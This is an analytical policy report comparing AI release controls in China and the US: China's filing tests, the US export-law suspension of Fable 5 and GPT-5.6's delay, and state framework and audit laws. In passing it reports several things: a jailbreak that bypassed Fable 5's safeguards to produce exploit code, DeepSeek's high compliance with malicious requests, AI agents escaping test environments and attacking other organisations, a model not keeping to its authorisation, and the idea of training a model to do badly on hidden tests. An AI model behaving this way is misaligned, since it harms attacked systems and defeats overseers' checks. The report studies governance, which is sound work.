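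The last row of the table, which limits refusals, is unusual among approval conditions. A model that refused every question would score 100% on the other two tests of its answers but fail this one. The questions it must answer cover subjects including China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company's chatbot has to give political answers that the authorities accept rather than avoid politics altogether. Regulators elsewhere could use the same method for less political purposes by pairing any requirement to refuse with a limit on refusing harmless requests.

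### What a score of 90% proves

If a company samples 1,000 questions, its model can give 100 unacceptable answers and still pass. The standard error of a 90% score is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% sampling error of about 1.9 points, so a model that scores exactly 90% probably has a true rate between 88.1% and 91.9%. (This treats the question bank as much larger than the sample. With the minimum bank of 2,000, the sample uses half the questions, and the error in estimating the score on the whole bank is about 1.3 points.)

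A company can exploit this error by repeating the test. A model with a true rate of 89% should fail, but it has about a 17% chance of passing on any one sample from a large question bank. If the company draws five separate samples and reports the best, the chance rises to about 60%. Neither document limits the number of attempts.

A bigger weakness is that the test averages results across all risks. A model could give an unacceptable answer to every question about terrorism and still pass easily if it answered everything else well. If 50 of the bank's 2,000 questions are about terrorism, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them, and the model is allowed 100 failures. The refusal test might not catch the problem either, because a bank of 500 needs only 20 questions on each risk. A sample of 300 would contain about 12 on terrorism, and the model can answer 15 questions it should refuse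 and still pass.

A separate pass mark for each risk would deal with this but require many more questions. With only 25 questions on terrorism, the sampling error around a 90% score would be about 12 percentage points.

Each failure also counts the same, so a sexist remark and a usable recipe for a nerve agent would each lower the model's score by one point in 1,000. That may be tolerable for common, mild faults, but a 90% pass mark is of little use against rare catastrophic failures, where a single bad answer can be unacceptable.

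The company also writes its own test questions. Under TC260-003, it may assess itself or hire an outside firm. If it assesses itself, at least three responsible people must sign the report, though one person may sign in two capacities. GB/T 45654 suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is sensible, but if the same questions are used in the final test, the score will overstate the model's safety. The provincial office's own questions should be harder to prepare for, so the results from them are probably more reliable.

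TC260-003 is also less strict than its numbers make it seem. A company that misses some requirements reports that it has "partially met" them and explains how it will meet the rest. The document does not specify whether the CAC will accept such a report.

### How many services have passed

China added 446 services to the national list in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China counted 1,245, plus 955 locally registered apps and features. National filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these figures count services, not models or companies.

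The CAC's notices list the services that pass but not how many are refused, so the pass rate is unknown, though some applicants fail. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time, for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the whole process took months.

Apple had the best-known delay. It began submitting parts of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in early 2025, and the Chinese authorities suspended their review that June, Sostav reports. The CAC did not register the service for iPhones until July 2026. By then Apple had arranged to use models from two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Baidu, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Apple Intelligence AI service cleared for use on iPhones in China* (2026). Registration for tablets and laptops followed in November, according to a headline shown alongside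 Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

The suspension coincided with a trade dispute between China and the United States. That doesn't prove a political motive, and Apple also needed time to adapt its service. But a regulator with no deadline and no duty to publish its reasons can easily impose the political delays that Castro fears in America.

The numbers show that an authority can apply a numerical condition to hundreds of services a year. This is possible partly because companies do most of the testing themselves, software can mark many of the answers, and local offices deal with the simpler apps. CAISI, with one small team, could not examine that many models if each took weeks of expert work.

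Many products still escape the system, at least for a while. Regulators dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of services and apps on the two lists in October, though some of these products may have been filed.

### What the tests do to models

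Researchers who put political questions to Chinese and American models have repeatedly found that the Chinese ones more often refuse or repeat the official position, for example on the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The filing rules don't fully explain this, because Chinese internet companies had to censor content long before 2023. But the rules may have changed where the censorship happens. Both documents define model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing, and apply the 90% mark to that output. A company can't pass just by putting a filter in front of the model, so it has a reason to train the censorship into the weights. If it does, people who download the model abroad get the censorship too.

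Evidence on other kinds of safety is less favourable. In September 2025 CAISI reported that R1-0528, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China in AI, so its choice of tests deserves some scrutiny, but the gap is very large. DeepSeek helped draft GB/T 45654, which calls for providers to monitor for attacks on their models but sets no pass mark for how well a model resists them.

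It is also uncertain how closely companies follow the standards. In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that firms racing to release new models will fully follow them. CSET thinks the standards mainly respond to the leadership's worry about objectionable content, and the list of risks supports this view. A model that could break into a bank's computers by itself could pass every test if it answered the sampled questions acceptably.

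### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

TC260-003 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for these risks. GB/T 45654, the newer standard, omits the passage, so it covers fewer of the risks that worry frontier AI researchers.

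Discussion of severe AI risks has moved to other documents, most of them not binding. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is advisory, and a service can get its filing number without being tested for either risk. A TC260 guide from the same month covers when companies should report emergencies, but Mondaq's examples of serious incidents from the guide are grave violations of socialist core values and large data leaks.

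An August 2025 draft on research ethics comes closer to an approval condition. Mondaq reports that certain projects, including research on systems that make highly autonomous decisions, would need a second review by outside experts after passing an initial one. This requirement would apply during development, well before the filing rules do. In October 2025, China also added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law that refers to ethics and to monitoring and assessing risks. In July 2026, its main planning agency promised faster work on a general AI law, according to Merits & Tree, so binding rules on dangerous capabilities could still follow.

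In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models and agents. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already registered with the authorities to publish models openly and license them abroad. The controls would cover companies that post model weights for foreigners to download, which the filing rules largely miss because these companies aren't offering a service to the Chinese public. But the controls are meant to keep important technology in China, and a model could satisfy them without anyone having tested whether it was dangerous.

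## Release control in the United States without a licensing law

No US statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. In the summer of 2026, however, American officials began deciding when the most capable models could reach the public, through a voluntary programme, a private letter to one company and a request to another. China, by contrast, publishes the scores that a chatbot must reach before launch.

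### Testing by agreement

The immediate worry was hacking. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose release it restricted. Castro quotes the company's warning that frontier systems may now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The government examined unreleased models mainly by asking developers for access. On 5 May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had already renegotiated older partnerships with other developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what the model could do for someone who got past them.

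The agreements are meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements". On the five-level scale of strength, they amount to a test with no veto, and developers can decline the test.

### The order of 2 June

In May President Trump refused to sign a draft executive order on frontier models because he thought it too burdensome. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical version that cut the government's early access to a model from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

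The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a scheme that works in three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is one.
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
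3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

The 30 days run before release to the trusted partners, not the public, and the order sets no length for the partners' early access. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March and the government used all 30 days, the partners would get the model on 31 March. If their early access lasted two weeks, the public would get it in mid-April.

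Neil Chilson, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, found that the order also sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for the government to give its views on who may be a trusted partner. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected mainly to the secrecy. Most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the order covers the model they are training. There is a reason to hide the test questions, since a developer who had seen them could train a model to do badly on them, but the government could still have published the threshold in general terms.

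Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Section 5(a), which proved more important within ten days, leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work.

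On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's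 own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and it badly wanted its product back. The government has offered less evidence for its side. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. He told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global (2026) reported. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials were worried about the model's capabilities behind the safeguards, but the public can't check this.

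Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), asked whether other available models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, what it would take to lift the restriction, and who would decide. A company facing an ordinary approval condition would know the answers to most of these questions before it applied.

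Lutnick lifted the restriction in two stages. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners, which let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

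DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick tied the withdrawal to such commitments. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not clear at the time which changes had persuaded him. Another developer could not tell from this whether a classifier would have been enough without the commitments. Lutnick used the language of a licensing authority when he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

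### What export law can do to a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export certain goods, software or technology. It can impose this requirement on a single company by privately sending it an "is-informed" letter. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Commerce had never issued a letter as broad as the Anthropic directive.

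The letter relied on two powers, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when an export might end up with military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the public record gives some factual basis for this fear, since the models reportedly had offensive uses. But it doubts that the law goes as far as the letter did, and its doubts seem well founded.

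The first question is what Commerce was controlling. In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a drawing of a missile engine. The letter did not name the item that Fable 5 was needed to make. An earlier rule, which the administration chose not to enforce, had covered model weights, but Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology.

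It is also unclear that anything was exported. A user in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software, without a transfer of technology or source code, is not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that it doesn't have that power yet. (This is weaker evidence than the three opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt.)

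The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter's licence requirement applied to every foreign person, whatever they wanted the model for.

Even on the government's reading, export law is a limited tool for AI safety because it restricts access by foreigners and gives Commerce no power to stop an American company from serving Americans. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from its other users. A developer that sold only to customers whose citizenship it had verified could have kept selling its model, although it would have had to deny its own foreign engineers access. Export law also sets no safety standard, so a model that helped American criminals break into American banks would comply as long as no foreigner could use it.

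A developer that receives such a letter can apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. If it applies, the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application. Kessler confirmed that no such interagency review took place before the letter to Anthropic, and said that none was required. The House members asked about a separate requirement in the 2018 Act for an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control.

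Commerce's decisions are difficult to challenge in court because the Act exempts them from most of the ordinary law under which courts review federal agencies. A challenger has to argue mainly that the department exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued partly on the first ground. Anthropic itself complied and negotiated, which was probably sensible for a company losing sales every day, but it meant that the department's order could achieve its purpose and end before a judge ruled on whether it was lawful. A developer also could not sue over section 3(c) of the June order, because section 5(c) denies anyone a right to enforce that order against the government.

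### A request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved customers, though OpenAI received no letter. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Axios' source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick wanted to know that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

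OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on 26 June. It went to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that it was unclear what made a customer eligible.

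OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected that such government intervention should not become the "long-term default", because it kept good tools from people who needed them, including those defending networks. OpenAI's own tests had put the model below its "Critical" level for hacking. The model had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not built a complete working attack by itself. The government therefore intervened below the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety framework, though the level that prompted it to act is not publicly known.

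On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given its "green light", Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary and said the company had made many changes during the process.

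OpenAI called the delay voluntary, and its talks with the administration about the release began before the order to Anthropic. That timing counts a little against the idea that OpenAI started talks because it feared a similar order. But it may have started them willingly and still agreed to the delay because of the order to Anthropic. Kessler removed some of the doubt in July, when a congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that any developer that departs from the path in the June order should by now expect BIS to use the "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models.

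### A framework nobody can read

The agencies' 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. Early that month, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Several senators wrote to ask what was in it.

A public commitment followed on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as a set of largely voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors to assess safety, that leaves open the possibility of later regulation. Skipping an audit would not be illegal, though breaking a promise to the president might harm the company.

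The table separates what is known of the practice from what is not.

| Part | Public | Not known |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The NSA director designates a model for its hacking ability | The benchmark and the threshold |
| Requirement | None in the June order; in practice, safeguards that satisfy officials | How strong the safeguards must be |
| Evidence | Up to 30 days' access for the government, and tests by CAISI | Which results count, and what they were for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 |
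| Decider | Lutnick for Fable 5 and Mythos 5; "US government leadership" for GPT-5.6 | Who has the last word if agencies disagree |
| Consequence of refusal | None under the June order, but Commerce may impose export controls | When Commerce would do so |
| Consequence of silence | The June order does not stop the developer from releasing; OpenAI waited for an answer | Whether the framework sets a deadline |

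### Licensing by another name

The Center for American Progress, a think tank generally close to the Democrats, calls this a de facto licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". Critics with different politics describe it similarly. Ball calls it informal licensing, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning old powers into a backdoor licence. The administration cites section 3(c) in response. This answer is legally sound, because that section limits only what the order itself authorises and Commerce acted under a different law. But as a description of how developers must now behave, it is hard to reconcile with Kessler's remark about tools.

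The Center worries more about abuse. It argues that without public rules, officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. They could also demand political changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. These cases are hypothetical, but there is reason for suspicion because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Department of War, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February.

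The evidence for that suspicion is mixed. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, officials also held back OpenAI, and they lifted the order within three weeks. But Anthropic got a legal order after its launch, while OpenAI got a request before its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also stayed on sale, although it could find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's tests. There may be an innocent explanation, such as that the Amazon report concerned Fable and not GPT-5.5. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated the companies unequally or responded to different facts.

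Castro opposes any prior approval. Writing in May, before the order, he predicted that laboratories would start to compete on their standing with regulators and that officials might impose conditions through government contracts, which would avoid a formal licence but leave developers just as uncertain. He would rather put the effort into fixing insecure software, which criminals were exploiting long before Mythos. These two cases, with 19 and 13 days lost, give only modest support to his claim that approval slows innovation. His claim that approval does not improve safety has more support than one might expect. If weaker models could already do what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5, the new classifier barely improved safety and made the product somewhat worse.

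The case for acting anyway depends on what officials could have known on 12 June, when they had a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a model with dangerous hacking skills, three days after its release to a huge number of people. If the bypass had been serious, each day spent checking the report would have given attackers another day to use the model. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. A temporary stop on thin evidence can be defended when the possible harm is large, but keeping the reasons secret after the danger has passed, or leaving the next developer to guess, is much harder to defend.

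Anthropic's position falls between these. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that a rule of recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would halt all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. Such a rule probably would have that effect, but the government never announced one. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak by how much new capability it gives, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on new capability. A government that used such a scale could still act within days, and developers would know roughly what it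 was looking for.

Some of this could happen without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in an existing holding category for new technologies, with technical parameters that apply to every developer alike. That would provide criteria and some equality of treatment. Kessler did not seem keen, telling the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The government would still need a new statute to give developers a better way to appeal or to cover models offered only to Americans, because a published control would do neither.

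## Company safety frameworks and outside auditors under state law

Before American officials began asking for delays, each of the leading AI developers had written its own release conditions in a safety framework, like the one the EU's Code of Practice calls for. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that hold large developers to their frameworks, and Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor.

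### A condition the developer sets for itself

A safety framework works in four steps. The developer defines a risk threshold, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. It then tests whether a model has reached that threshold. If it has, the framework specifies which safeguards the model needs. Someone at the company then decides whether those safeguards are good enough for the model to go ahead.

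OpenAI's 2025 framework required adequate safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, and during development as well for models at the "Critical" level. A group of staff reviewed the evidence and advised the company's leaders, who made the decision. The developer therefore writes the requirement, produces the evidence and judges it, and it loses money if it withholds approval.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. No statute required this decision, and giving up a major release is expensive, so a self-imposed condition can evidently hold. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure because its agents had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, and a second public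 disaster would have been very damaging. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do under less pressure.

Anthropic had revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that February, dropping a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

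A serious argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But if three developers were within two months of one another, none would have a significant lead. If all three had adopted Anthropic's rule, none would pause, even if each were willing to pause along with the others. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Developers can't easily solve this problem individually, which is a good reason for a law that binds them all.

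### What three state laws add

The state laws mostly require developers to keep their own safety commitments. California's SB 53 came first, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 largely follow its model. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar apart from Illinois's audit provisions.

| Part | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
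| Models and developers covered | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same | The same |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Trigger | Being a large developer, and releasing a new or substantially changed model | The same | The same |
| Requirement | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each release, and report serious incidents within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | As in New York, plus a yearly audit |
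| Evidence | The developer's own documents | The same | The same, plus the auditor's report |
| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Consequence of a breach | A fine of up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | As in New York |
| Consequence of silence | The model ships | The model ships | The model ships |

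None of these laws lets an official stop a release on safety grounds. The state's attorney general can only seek a fine afterwards, and the fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. Even a company that barely meets the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state from 2027 without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles an approval condition, but the statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and contains nothing about safety. The penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

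The laws make it riskier for a developer to ignore its own framework. Suppose a framework forbids releasing any model that scores above 40% on a weapons test until the developer has added certain safeguards. Under all three laws, a developer that releases such a model without those safeguards can be fined, whereas before it would have faced only criticism.

The developer can still change the framework. It could raise the limit to 50%, release the model the next day and, under the Illinois law, take up to 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Leaving the old version online in the meantime might count as a misleading statement, which the law also forbids. SB 53 has the same 30-day rule. It was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it did not prevent the change.

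*How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes a policy analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, who complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". The best reply is that legislators know too little to write a stricter law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later laws will need. The law leaves risk management to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and gives the government ways to check their claims.

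That reply depends on the right information reaching the government, and SB 53's reporting rules leave a large gap. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. An attack that only showed how a catastrophe might happen could therefore go unreported, although it is probably the most useful evidence a regulator could get.

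### The ban that New York dropped

The RAISE Act was stricter when New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, as well as a court order against the developer.

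Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The 2026 amendments replaced most of the text with a version close to SB 53, removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already seen state bills moving from liability towards transparency after California's SB 1047 failed, and the amendments completed that shift.

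The ban wouldn't have been an approval condition either, because the developer would have judged the risk and nobody outside the company would have examined the model before release. The attorney general could have disputed the developer's judgement in court. But a court order could have kept a dangerous model off the market, and none of the three laws now provides for anything similar.

Developers fairly complained that the bill didn't define "unreasonable". Courts regularly apply that word to cars and ladders, where they can draw on a long record of accidents and on other makers' designs. A judge asked to rule on loss of control in 2027 would have had almost nothing to compare the model with.

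### An audit in Illinois, step by step

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. From 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, if that is later, the process runs as follows:

1. The developer hires an auditor each year. The auditor must have experience of working with experts in frontier model safety, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays, but the fee can't depend on the findings.
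2. The developer gives the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. It may make the auditor read them on company premises and restrict copying and note-taking.
3. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and release reports. It also examines internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.
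4. The auditor signs a report that describes its methods, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the rules. It may recommend improvements.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The outside audit resembles a financial audit more than a crash test. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. A company whose framework sets a dangerously high threshold could get a clean report by testing carefully against it. The law gives the auditor a right to "materials" but doesn't mention a right to test the model.

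A yearly audit is also slow. If a developer releases a model every two months, the auditor may be reporting on six models the public is already using. David Robinson, who recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (2026).

A bad audit report does not block a model or bring an automatic fine. The attorney general would have to sue over the underlying breach, possibly with access only to the redacted version of the report. Still, an audit creates a record that a company can't easily disown later, and employees who want more testing can cite it. These benefits are modest, and California and New York require no comparable audit.

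### California's registry and verification organizations

California has taken the opposite approach and started with the auditors. In 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two complementary bills. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, a June version of the bill barred conflicts of interest that would impair an auditor's independence and protected whistleblowers on the auditor's staff. It also let the state investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

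SB 813 supplies the standards. As the bill stood in July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a seven-member commission would begin work by July 2027. It would include two people from AI businesses, an academic, representatives of workers and civil society, the attorney general and the head of the state accountancy board. The commission would write two kinds of standard:

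- A minimum compliance standard, for checking whether an AI system meets California law.
- An advanced safety standard, for checking whether it goes well beyond the law and achieves demonstrable results on safety.

Any registered auditor could check minimum compliance. An independent verification organization (IVO) would be an auditor the state has designated as competent to judge the harder question of whether a system's risk is low enough given its purpose and foreseeable misuse.

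Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. An IVO's approval would be voluntary, and a developer that failed to earn it could still release its model. An early version of SB 813 would have rewarded certified developers with a defence against some injury lawsuits. The July version had no such defence, and it provided that failing to meet one of the commission's standards would not by itself make a developer liable. This avoids the risk that a careless certifier would take away victims' claims, but it gives developers little reason to pay for certification unless customers or insurers start asking for it.

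At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that a register of auditors was premature because nobody had agreed how to judge an auditor's quality. It warned that poor audits would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by creating a commission to write standards. Until the commission publishes them, a place on the register will mostly show that an auditor has met rules on independence and disclosure, and customers could easily mistake it for proof of skill.

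### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on the company it examines has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they will be invited back (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

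Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer unhappy with the result can still hire a different auditor the following year. An auditor with four clients paying equal fees would lose a quarter of its income if one left, and it couldn't easily find a replacement because so few companies train frontier models. Accountants face the same pressure, but a large accounting firm has thousands of other clients.

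Manufacturers in Europe have long paid private certifiers to assess them, and the worst failure of this system involved breast implants. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. Its auditors visited regularly but announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured too often. By then, roughly 300,000 or more women had received them.

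In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read the manufacturer's business records unless it had evidence that a device might not comply. The claimant had argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless found the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, negligent. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to device makers at least once every five years.

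This history shows how little a certifier may find if it visits by appointment and checks procedures but not products. It doesn't prove that fees corrupted TÜV Rheinland, which PIP deceived along with everyone else. An Illinois auditor could miss problems in much the same way, since a developer would only need to leave an unfavorable test result out of the file.

Better evidence about how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system at randomly selected factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories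 then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose their auditors. Smoke is also easier to audit than AI, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney and expose a false reading, while two honest experts may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. The result is still strong, and it supports having the state assign auditors and recheck some of their work.

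### What auditors can see, and how many there are

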